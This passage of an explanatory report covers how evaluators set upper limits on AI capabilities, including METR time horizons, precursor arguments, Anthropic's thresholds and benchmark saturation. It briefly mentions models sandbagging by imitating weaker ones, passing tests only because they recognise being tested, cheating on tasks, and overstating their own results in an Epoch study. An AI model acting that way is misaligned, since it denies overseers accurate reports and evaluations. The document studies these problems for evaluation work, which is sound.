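In a small enough model, the partition argument can nearly work using evidence from inside the model, which doesn't depend on cooperation. When Gross and colleagues removed the part that lets a number's position affect its weight, their models' accuracy stayed at about 99.9%. A model that ignored order entirely would give the same answer to 3, 7, 1, 2 as to 7, 3, 1, 2, so it could not name the first number in a list. But the parts of these models that respond to position are small, not zero, and a proof would have to show that they never change the answer. Someone could also retrain the model to use them.

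In larger models, researchers can't be confident that they have found everything. The crosscoder's description of the story-writing model recovered over 90% of the first layer's contribution to performance, but only 13% of the last layer's. A rare skill could easily be in the part it missed. Even in toy networks, it is hard to tell whether an explanation is complete. Before Wu, Jaburi and colleagues studied the networks that combine rearrangements, two other teams had published rival explanations of how those networks work, and both had overlooked important structure.

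Apparent successes can also mislead. Researchers often use probes, which are simple classifiers trained to recognise something in a model's internal activity. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a review of six years of workshop papers, describes probes that distinguished types of reasoning very accurately, but did so by detecting the format of the tasks rather than how the model was reasoning. A tester who relied on such a probe might conclude that a kind of reasoning was absent when only the familiar task format was missing.

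The argument also assumes that the skill has only one possible mechanism. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) discusses neural networks that learn to add as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. Some turn the numbers into angles and add the angles, which researchers call the clock algorithm. Others use the pizza algorithm, which works from the midpoint between two positions on the circle. Someone who searched a pizza network for the clock algorithm would not find it, even though the network can add correctly. If a task this simple has two solutions, nobody is likely to have a full list of the ways to break into a computer system.

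The most serious difficulty is that a model may not store the skill anywhere. Even a complete inspection of the rules of Conway's Game of Life would reveal no mechanism for playing Tetris, because the game is encoded in the starting pattern. Similarly, a model that can follow written instructions, keep notes and run programs may be able to perform a new task by reading a manual. Its weights need to contain only the general abilities to read, plan and correct mistakes, which developers work hardest to provide. Inspecting the model before the task would therefore reveal nothing specific to remove or rule out.

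This objection is weaker if the conditions exclude the manual and the tools, or if the skill depends on facts that the model could neither derive nor look up. Evidence that the weights lack those facts could then support a narrow ceiling, which would no longer hold once someone supplied the facts.

### Interpretability as one input among several

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, one of the founders of mechanistic interpretability, once thought that the field offered a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He gave up that view in 2025 in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with him, reported that Nanda considered the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead". Nanda was writing about deception, but most of his reasons apply equally to ability. Researchers have no independent record of what a network is doing to check their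 explanations against. Models seem to contain a long tail of messy rules of thumb alongside the parts that make sense. Proving that something is absent would also require knowing how much of the model needs explaining, and he asks whether that is 90%, 99% or 99.99%.

One reader of Nanda's essay suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and discard the rest. They would then be building a new system whose parts are all known, instead of trying to show that the original model lacks an ability. Another reader objected that no explanation so far accounts for more than about 20–50% of even the tiny parts of models it covers. A further reply was that parts that make sense individually may do something unexpected together. The Game of Life supports this objection, since every cell in it is perfectly understood, yet the cells can produce unexpected patterns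 together.

Nanda was less sure about what large numbers of AI researchers might achieve, and that uncertainty matters more now that AI does more of the research. He never concluded that people should stop looking inside models. Internal methods and behavioural tests make different mistakes, so each can catch some of what the other misses. For instance, internal methods may help show whether a model passes a test only because it recognises that it is being tested.

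When setting a ceiling, finding a mechanism is stronger evidence than failing to find one. Suppose testers think there is a 30% chance that a model has a hidden ability. Their search of the model's internals detects the ability in 60% of models that have it and raises a false alarm in 5% of those that don't. If the search finds something, the probability rises to 84%, which is enough to justify withdrawing a working bound and testing again. If it finds nothing, the probability falls only to 15%.

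The detection rate in this example is invented, and a real one would have to come from trials on models with known hidden abilities. The auditing game for sandbagging was such a trial, and the testers did badly even with access to the models' internal activity.

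## What upper limits have developers and evaluators claimed, and how long did they last?

Developers have to decide whether to release a model even though neither tests nor its internals can prove what it is unable to do. Many follow safety policies that set thresholds, which are levels of ability above which a model needs stronger safeguards. To release a model with ordinary safeguards, a developer therefore has to argue that the model's abilities are below the threshold, which is a claim about an upper limit. Since 2025, companies and outside evaluators have made enough dated claims of this kind for people to check some of them against what happened next.

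### The inability argument

Suppose a developer's threshold is the ability to break into a well-defended company network without human help. Building such a network for every test is expensive, so testers may give the model an easier task that it should master first, called a precursor. The argument that the model is below the threshold then has four premises:

1. The model can cause the feared harm only if it can break into a well-defended network.
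2. A model that could do that could also break into a small, undefended network.
3. The model can't break into the small network, even when testers do everything they can to help it succeed.
4. Nobody will improve the model enough to reach the threshold before the next round of tests.

The gap in difficulty between the two networks is the safety margin. Poor elicitation and sandbagging can both undermine the claim that the model can't do the easier task. Even with perfect testing, the argument can fail because the precursor may not come first.

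A task can be much easier for people without being easier for a model. In 2025, METR noted that AI agents could solve many hour-long programming problems but made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. Anyone who had used party planning as a precursor for programming would have set the limit far too low. A precursor is safer if it is a necessary part of the dangerous task, as getting into at least one computer is for taking over a network. But a test covers only some ways of getting in, and a model that can't exploit an outdated program might still guess an employee's password.

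A genuine precursor may also give too little warning. If the difficulty of the tasks that models can do doubles every d months, and the dangerous task is m times as hard as the precursor, the margin lasts about

d × log₂ m months.

An eightfold margin lasts 21 months if the difficulty of the tasks models can complete doubles every seven months, but only 12 if it doubles every four. Barnett and Thiergart worry that a model might cross the whole gap between two tests. Whether that happens depends partly on the doubling time, which nobody knows in advance.

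By autumn 2025, leading developers had stopped relying on this argument in biology for their newest models. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think among the models released with extra safeguards. The companies couldn't prove that these models would help someone make a weapon, but they dropped the claimed upper limit because they could no longer rule that out.

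### A limit for six months

METR has gone further than most evaluators by giving an upper limit with a number and a time period. In its 2025 report on GPT-5, METR concluded that further incremental development was very unlikely to reach either of two dangerous levels: AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast, or AI that can acquire and defend the computers and money it needs to operate independently of people. METR calls the second rogue replication. That November, it tested a successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and extended the claim by six months.

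METR began with the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. The estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the existing trend, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. METR then looked for reasons the estimate might be too low and projected it forward.

| Estimate | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2 h 42 min |
| Leaving out seven faulty tasks | 3 h 28 min |
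| Counting cheating as success | 3 h 50 min |
| Top of the 95% confidence interval | 5 h 50 min |
| Worst case for OpenAI's models in April 2026 | 13 h 25 min |
| Upper limit for most ways of projecting the trend | 20 h |

For the worst case, METR resampled its data many times to get a range of starting points and growth rates, and took a value that only 2.5% of the projections exceeded. It also assumed that OpenAI might have had an equally good model in private use 60 days before the release. A rough calculation shows how METR could have reached a figure near 20 hours. If the horizon was 5.8 hours, the top of the confidence interval, two months before the release, and doubled every four months, the faster of the two trends METR had measured, then seven months after that starting point, in April 2026, it would be 5.8 × 2^(7/4), or about 20 hours.

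METR then had to show that 20 hours was too short to be dangerous. An agent at that level would still fail more than half the time at jobs such as rebuilding a Flash video game by playing it. It would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks about a quarter of the 20 hours long. On research speed, METR reasoned that, in at least some areas, programmers need more than a tenth as long to review and correct AI-written code as they would to write it themselves. AI therefore couldn't make them ten times as fast while they still had to do all that checking. METR also expected agents to do worse in the real world than on its tests, so it treated the test results as rough upper limits on what they could do there.

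The tests couldn't cover everything the argument depended on, so METR relied on statements from OpenAI for the rest. OpenAI said that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, that training hadn't directly pushed the model to hide bad intentions in its reasoning, and that METR was aware of every known technique for drastically improving performance. METR assumed these statements were true without verifying them. OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve the report before METR could publish it.

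METR made an explicit exception for breaks in the trend, such as a breakthrough in algorithms or an especially large increase in computing power.

On METR's own measure, the limit seems to have held. The longest estimate by early March 2026 was about 12 hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On 8 May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* first warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable, which suggests that no earlier estimate had exceeded 16 hours. But METR doesn't measure every model, and outsiders can't check the claim for models that OpenAI didn't release. The GPT-5 report also held up in its first few months, since GPT-5's successor was only slightly better.

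The limit applied to a typical task of a given length, not to the hardest task an agent could do. Within those six months, agents wrote a C compiler, which would take a person working alone many weeks or months. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% time horizon is therefore a useful summary of ability but a poor ceiling for any particular task.

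The exception for breaks in trend may have applied sooner than anyone realised. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises a later METR investigation, which found that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's help with research probably explained most of the change. If that is right, progress at one leading developer was departing from its old trend just as METR was projecting the trend at another. METR published this finding only a year later, after getting special access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Such an exception protects people only if somebody can detect a break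 before the limit expires, though in this case the margin was wide enough that the delay didn't matter.

### Why the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.6 ran away

The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than three times METR's 20-hour limit because the model had solved most of the long tasks in the test.

METR fits a curve to each model's results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it as

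ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. A higher α means a more able model, and a higher β means that success falls off faster as tasks get longer. At the 50% horizon, h, the left-hand side is zero, so log₂ h = α/β.

If β is 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, the odds of success, p / (1 − p), are h/t. A model with a two-hour horizon then has even odds on a two-hour task, one to two on a four-hour task, and four to one on a half-hour task. This slope is realistic, because odds of four to one mean an 80% chance of success, and METR expected the 80% horizon to be about a quarter of the 50% horizon.

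Suppose the ten longest tasks in a test each take 16 hours, and a model attempts each once. The number it solves gives an estimate of p, its chance of solving such a task, and a 95% upper limit on p. Multiplying the odds, p/(1 − p), by 16 hours converts each value into a time horizon.

| Tasks solved | Best estimate of the horizon | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 4 hours | 16 hours |
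| 5 of 10 | 16 hours | 56 hours |
| 8 of 10 | 64 hours | 420 hours |
| 9 of 10 | 144 hours | 3,100 hours |
| 10 of 10 | none | none |

Going from two to five solved tasks raises the upper limit by 40 hours, while going from eight to nine raises it by more than 2,600 hours. The odds of success are eleven times as high at a 99% success rate as at 90%, but ten tasks can't distinguish the two rates. If the system solves all ten tasks, the data are compatible with any horizon. METR's real calculation uses tasks of many lengths, so its limits don't grow at exactly this rate, but they grow for the same reason.

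Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR had 19 software engineering tasks in its suite that it estimated would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least sometimes, but only four reliably. The model's upper limit therefore depended heavily on its failures on the 15 tasks it did not solve reliably, and a few faulty tasks among them could have changed that limit considerably.

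A test in this condition is saturated. As Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains, a very good model and an extremely good one both score 100%, so their scores don't show which is better. METR had some warning of this. In November 2025, it estimated the horizon of a hypothetical composite agent that matched the best real agent on each task. The estimate was about 10 hours, or 15.5 without the faulty tasks. Three months later, on a slightly larger suite, a single real model's estimated horizon was 12 hours.

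Adding long tasks tightens the upper limit, but only temporarily. METR (2026) increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 in January 2026, which cut the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. About three weeks later, METR published its figure for Opus 4.6, and even after a correction in March the upper limit was 5.5 times the estimate.

The human times are another source of error, because only five of the 31 longest tasks had measured times. Across all 228 tasks, METR used an expert's estimate instead for 29%, according to Nguyen and Fithian. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3. That would put Opus 4.6's horizon anywhere from 5 to 28 hours. The growth rate changed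 by less than 10% in each version of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than the level, but setting an upper limit requires both.

### Sixteen researchers and a new threshold

Anthropic had its own threshold for research ability, which a model would reach if it could fully replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher who works remotely. The company's tests had ruled this out for earlier models, but Opus 4.6 reached the top of what those tests could measure. Anthropic then asked 16 of its researchers whether the model met the threshold. They said no, and Anthropic treated the model as below it.

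The survey had an advantage over a test because the researchers were asked about the dangerous ability itself, so the conclusion didn't depend on a precursor coming first. They also used the model for ordinary work, which is messier than a benchmark and closer to the job in question. But they could judge only what they had seen it do with the tools and prompts they had tried, and they worked for the company that wanted to release it. Because all sixteen used the same tools in the same building, they may all have missed the same thing, so their answers don't support even the statistical limit that sixteen independent failures would have given.

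The answer may well have been right, and later models' successes don't refute it, because it was only about Opus 4.6. But it stopped being a reliable guide to where Anthropic's models stood relative to dangerous research ability in less than a year.

By July 2026 Anthropic's policy contained a threshold for the speed of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic meets it if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. The threshold doesn't require a model to replace anyone. In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. After reading METR's investigation, Cotra thought Anthropic had already met it. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share offering that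 it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

The February survey and the November filing don't contradict each other, because a laboratory could double its speed while every junior researcher keeps their job. But the newer threshold can lead a developer to act earlier because, unlike an upper limit based on tests of finished models, it covers expected progress as well as past progress.

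### METR's harder tasks

Replacing a saturated test takes a lot of human labour. Having two specialists attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours, more than a year and a half of full-time work for one person, not including the time to invent the tasks. Newer models may be able to do most of the test by the time it is ready.

On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks that models could finish was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

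With growth like that, the curve shows no sign of a ceiling. METR had earlier explained that it didn't fit a curve that eventually levels off because the early part of such a curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the plateau.

The relationship between task length and difficulty might also change for longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, while difficulty rose fairly steadily at other lengths. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Cotra suggests that something similar could happen with very long projects, because people can usually divide a year's work into pieces that take a few weeks each. If that were always possible, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make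 progress on projects of any size, and they would abruptly exceed a limit projected from the old trend. She doubts this approach will work completely, since dividing a six-month project cleanly may itself take two months.

The November update also included tasks that models still did badly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. Models were asked to design new AI evaluations and produced none that METR's staff considered useful. They were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks call for judgement, and no program can check the answers, which makes it harder to train models on them by reinforcement learning.

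Neither result looks like a durable limit. The same article reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were "clearly below" it. This seems to conflict with the statement that none of the designs was useful, unless the bar was slightly lower than usefulness. Either way, models had improved from plainly inadequate to nearly good enough in a year.

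AI models have done worse on real workplace tasks than their benchmark scores suggest. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data from inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios mean little because the two kinds of figure are based on very different tasks, but their direction supports METR's assumption in 2025 that benchmarks overstate what agents can do in practice.

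That assumption made METR's limit safer, and for the same reason these workplace results are poor upper limits. An agent may fail at an office task because nobody told it something that every employee knows. Giving it the missing information could raise its performance without changing the model.

### How quickly other negative results expired

FrontierMath is a set of hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its most difficult part. When Epoch introduced Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. Epoch declared the tier saturated, and the first score could no longer be taken as a sign of what AI couldn't do.

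AISI's simulated networks lasted a shorter time. No model had beaten even the small, weakly defended one until Claude Mythos Preview did in April 2026. On 1 December AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, about its hardest network so far, which was hardened and had no deliberate way in. Both models took it over without human help in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

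A set-up mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, and the network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show that they could take over a well-defended company. It still suggests that a precursor may provide little protection, because a developer who relied on failure on the small network as a safety margin for the hard one would have had less than eight months between the first success on each.

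On 14 January 2026, Cotra gave a median forecast of about 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours. By 5 March she had abandoned the forecast as much too low, because Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours with ten months still to go. Her new guess was more than 100 hours. GPT-6 Astra reportedly has a horizon of a working week, or about 40 hours, which would mean that her January median was well short and that models had still not reached her March guess by November. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that people can overcorrect after a predicted limit proves too low.

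Most of these limits failed because new models exceeded them. The 5% score on FrontierMath may still fairly describe what the best model of July 2025 could do under those conditions. GPT-4 Turbo's low score on hacking tasks didn't hold even for the same model, because a better scaffold raised it without changing the weights. A developer deciding whether to keep an old model available should worry mainly about limits that can be exceeded with the same weights, while a government predicting what AI will be able to do next year also has to account for new models.

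The record also makes upper limits seem somewhat less durable than they are. People who build benchmarks choose problems just beyond the best current models, because a test that every model will fail for ten years is of little use to them. Developers then work on the skills that the tests measure. Limits that hold also attract little attention, so METR's uneventful six months are easier to overlook than a sudden jump in scores on a famous benchmark.

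Other negative results are hard to classify as limits that lasted or limits that were passed. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published on 7 October 2026, Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently found and that the models had not been exposed to. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both described their results as better than they were. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so their results can't show whether they could have invented it.

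## Is it reasonable to state an approximate upper limit?

Many of the limits that evaluators claimed in 2025 and 2026 lasted only months, but developers still have to estimate what their next model can't do. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) holds that current tests are generally not sufficient to rule out a harmful capability. That is true if ruling out a capability means being certain that the model lacks it. But a model's failure on a test can still make it much less likely that the model has the capability, and the case for stating approximate limits starts from this kind of evidence.

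### How much a failure should change a tester's mind

Let π be the probability, before the test, that a model has some ability, and let d be the probability that the test would detect the ability if the model had it. If the test never raises a false alarm, Bayes' rule gives

P(able | failed) = π(1 − d) / (π(1 − d) + 1 − π).

Suppose testers think there is a 30% chance that a model has an ability. If their test would detect the ability 90% of the time, the model's failure lowers that estimate to 0.03/0.73, or 4%. If the test would detect it only half the time, failure lowers the estimate to 0.15/0.85, or 18%. Testers who began at 70%, perhaps because the previous model had nearly succeeded, would still estimate 19% after the model failed the better test.

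If a model still fails at a task after serious efforts to make it succeed, that is evidence that it lacks the ability, even though it isn't proof. But d, the probability that testing would reveal the ability if the model had it, is itself unknown. If the model is imitating a weaker one, d may be close to zero however long the testing lasts. For this reason, *What Lies Beyond Perception* treats any upper limit inferred from behaviour as conditional on the model's cooperation.

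Testers can estimate d, the share of a model's abilities that their tests find, by planting abilities in models and counting how many they detect, as in the auditing game. They can also take older models and calculate what share of the abilities known today showed up in the original tests. This second method takes less work, but it overestimates d because it leaves out abilities that nobody has found yet.

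Running more tests helps less than it seems to if the tests share a fault. Suppose there is a 30% probability that a model has some ability, and it then fails five tests, each with an independent 50% chance of detecting that ability if it exists. The probability falls to 1.3%. But if there is a 20% chance that all five tests lack a tool the model needs, and so could not have detected the ability, the probability falls only to about 9%. Failing a thousand more tests of the same kind could not lower it below about 8%, while failing a single test without the fault, with the same 50% chance of detection, would lower it from 9% to 5%. Testers with a fixed budget should therefore usually spend some of it on people who work differently from them.

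### Reasoning from other tasks

Testers can use failures at simpler tasks as evidence of a limit, as well as failures at the feared task itself. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) distinguishes direct arguments, in which a model fails to manipulate people in a realistic trial, from indirect ones, in which it lacks a skill that manipulation is assumed to require, such as planning or understanding what others believe. If abilities come in a fixed order of difficulty, a failure low in the order is strong evidence that the model also lacks the abilities above it. This evidence is also easier to get, since a realistic trial of manipulation needs human participants. The weakness, as with precursor tests, is that the order may not be the same for models as for people.

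An evaluator could also estimate an upper limit from the tasks that models do well. Developers train models heavily with reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers, so scores in these areas are probably fairly close to the best the models can do at the budgets used in training. On messier work, such as running a small business, models may have much more ability than they show. To allow for this, the evaluator could assume that, with better elicitation, a model would do as well on the messy task as on the trained ones. If it handles 40-hour programming jobs but only 5-hour planning jobs, the evaluator would use 40 hours as the approximate upper limit for both.

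This is a sensible way to build in a margin, but it isn't a guarantee. Nobody knows exactly how to match a programming task with a planning task of equal difficulty, and a model might have some unusual talent that exceeds anything it shows in mathematics. Much larger test-time budgets could also raise performance on both kinds of task. The method has also become less useful because scores on checkable tasks are now so high. When models can solve nearly every problem in the hardest part of FrontierMath and take over hardened networks, assuming they are equally good at everything else rules out very little.

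### Methods that nobody has tried yet

The most serious objection to stating an upper limit for a particular model is that people rarely study one model for long. Thousands of researchers spent years getting the most out of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network from 2015, and BERT, a language model from 2018. Few if any later models have had comparable attention. Companies now replace their best models every few months, so researchers have little reason to keep working on an old one.

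Nobody has run a trial that comes close to testing whether a strong team could get today's best models to do nearly all of today's AI research, given four years and a tenth of the computing used to pre-train them. Most people would say it couldn't, but they would be judging without such a trial, and the models would be four years old by the time anyone finished one.

Defenders of approximate limits reply that trends can make a claimed limit more or less plausible even if nobody has tested it with more effort. If each tenfold increase in effort has helped less than the one before, the next will probably help little too. They can also point out that METR's attempts to improve its scaffolds gained less than waiting about six months for developers to improve post-training. Better scaffolds may have had little more to add, but post-training clearly got more out of the same base model, so this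 evidence also counts against a limit.

Trends are also a poor guide to new kinds of methods. The public had no reasoning models until late 2024, so a limit estimated in 2023 from the gains from better prompting would have left out the technique that mattered most. A limit has to account for later methods for as long as the model's weights exist, which may be only a year if the developer then deletes them.

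### Decisions need numbers

A strict evaluator can't rule out that a language model from 2019 would help design a weapon, given some scaffold that nobody has imagined. The same is true of every general-purpose model, so saying that the risk "cannot be ruled out" doesn't help anyone decide which models need stronger safeguards. An official choosing between two models needs estimates of that risk, such as 1% for one and 20% for the other, even if both are rough.

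Critics answer that releasing a dangerous model may be far worse than holding back a harmless one. That is a good reason to require a lower probability of the ability before release. If a wrongful release is 1,000 times as bad as a needless delay, a developer should release the model only if that probability is below about 0.1%. If the probability starts at 30%, a single test that the model fails could lower it that far only if the test would have detected the ability 99.8% of the time. Nobody has shown that a test of a frontier model comes close to that detection rate.

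An estimate is still meaningful despite the asymmetry, but even an honest one may not justify going ahead. If the harm is only ten times as bad as the delay, though, the risk must be below about 9%, and the test with 90% detection meets that threshold.

### A theorem and a guess about neural networks

These arguments are about particular models. People have also claimed that a whole method had reached its limit, and the best-known of these claims began with a correct proof.

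In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt described the perceptron, an early neural network. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert analysed a version in which each unit receives input from some of the points in an image, and the network outputs yes if a weighted sum of the units' outputs exceeds a threshold. They proved that such a network can't determine whether the number of dark points is odd unless at least one unit receives input from every point.

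Two points are enough to show why. Suppose each unit takes one point as input and outputs 1 if it is dark, and the network has weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold t. With no dark points the output must be no, so t is at least 0. With one dark point the output must be yes, so w₁ and w₂ are each greater than t, and their sum is greater than 2t. Since t is at least 0, the sum is also greater than t, so the network outputs yes for two dark points, when the correct output is no. Training cannot fix this, because the argument holds for every choice of weights.

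The theorem is still true, but it doesn't cover networks with more layers. These can compute whether the count is odd for small groups of points and then combine the results, so no single unit needs input from the whole image. Researchers already knew in 1969 that layered networks could compute any function of this kind, but they didn't have a good way to train them.

Minsky and Papert were also pessimistic about those networks, but for different reasons. In a 1971 report to their funders, they wrote that virtually nothing was known about what a network with an extra layer could compute, but that they believed it "can do little more than can a low order perceptron". In the 1988 edition of their book, they predicted that networks trained by gradient descent, which adjusts weights step by step, would fail to scale up. Today's language models have many layers and are trained by gradient descent.

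In the introduction to their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert complained that people used words such as "parallel" and "serial" as if they had exact technical meanings. They responded by proving theorems, and what they proved was correct. Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?* records that Papert later retold the episode as a fairy tale, in which the book was a weapon "purporting to prove" that neural networks could never fulfil their promise as models of the mind, a broader claim than the book's theorems supported.

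### Puzzles that reasoning models could not finish

The 2025 dispute over reasoning models began with experiments rather than a theorem. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested models from several companies on four kinds of puzzle whose size could be increased step by step. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks to another peg, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves. In another, River Crossing, pairs of people must cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom.

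Shojaee and colleagues at Apple gave the models up to 64,000 tokens and no tools. The models solved small puzzles but failed almost completely beyond a certain size, which was around eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi. Near that point they also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution method in the prompt made no real difference. The researchers concluded that current approaches might be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

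Lawsen (2025) objected in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that some of the failures were unavoidable. At about ten tokens a move, writing out the solution for 13 disks takes 82,000 tokens, more than the models could produce. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat for three, but models had scored zero for not finding one. Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks. They nearly always got it right, although there were too few trials for a reliable success rate.

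In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, and their main result still held. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks takes 255 moves, or about 2,600 tokens, and the models typically made their first wrong move around move 40. They failed River Crossing at three pairs, where the solution has 11 moves. Lawsen accepts that accuracy collapsed well before the token limit and suggests that the models were cutting long answers short, but that can't explain an illegal move so early.

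Later experiments partly supported both sides. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, and it still began to fail at about eight disks. However, it reliably solved River Crossing for 100 pairs with a boat for four, and had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. Bigger puzzles weren't necessarily harder, which makes it risky to infer a limit from an assumed order of difficulty.

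Then Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, using a small model with no extended reasoning. Each call to the model produced a single move from the current position. The system discarded overlong or badly formatted replies and repeated each call until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. If a call is right with probability p and all the wrong votes go to one alternative, the chance that a step succeeds is

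p³ / (p³ + (1 − p)³).

If a model makes one error in a thousand calls, its chance of completing 1,048,575 moves unaided without a mistake is about 10^-456. Voting raises that chance to 99.9%, and the actual run had no errors. This shows that a system built from such models could execute a long solution that the models fail to execute in one go. It doesn't show that the model could have planned the solution, because the prompt supplied the strategy and people had divided up the task.

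The collapse may not have been a breakdown of reasoning at all. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that small errors in how a model attends to earlier tokens build up until they cross a threshold. In a simple case their formula becomes

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r·c²)),

where c is the length of the task and r is a noise rate. With r at one in ten thousand, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at 100, 22% at 200 and 6% at 400. On a graph that looks like a collapse, though nothing special happens at any particular length. The full formula, which has one more adjustable number, fitted most of the results from three models, eight tasks and about 200,000 prompts, but it failed completely in one case.

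The Apple experiments therefore support a ceiling for certain early-2025 models working within the test's budget and writing out every move without tools. Talk of fundamental barriers went well beyond that evidence, much as Minsky and Papert's guess went beyond their theorem. Excluding tools was reasonable for studying how models reason, but readers who wanted to know what AI systems could do needed the results with tools.

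### From one model to "AI"

Readers often overlook such conditions, and authors sometimes leave them out. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers from 2022 to 2026 that tested language models in medicine, law, programming, education, science and other fields. The study used a language model to extract details from the papers, then used Epoch AI's index of general capability to compare the best model tested in each paper with the best one available at the time of testing.

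The median paper was 10.45 points behind, and the gap grew by about four points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. In an estimated 52.5% of abstracts, the conclusion was about AI or language models in general rather than the model tested. Among papers with full text available that covered models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% said whether it was on.

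Missing settings can matter a lot in combination. In an example from Gringras and Salahshoor, nine settings, such as tools, prompts and reasoning mode, each preserve 90% of a model's performance. Together they would preserve 39% if their effects were independent, though such effects usually aren't.

The lag is uncertain because most papers didn't give test dates, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to assume that testing took place 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and used a model scored on the index, the median gap was only 3.5 points. They also expected papers with negative conclusions to have used weaker models than papers with positive ones, but found no clear sign of this. The audit still shows how easily a finding that one model failed at diagnosis under particular settings becomes a claim that AI can't diagnose, but it doesn't show that sceptics chose weak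 models or that a better model would change any particular conclusion.

### What a defensible limit has to name

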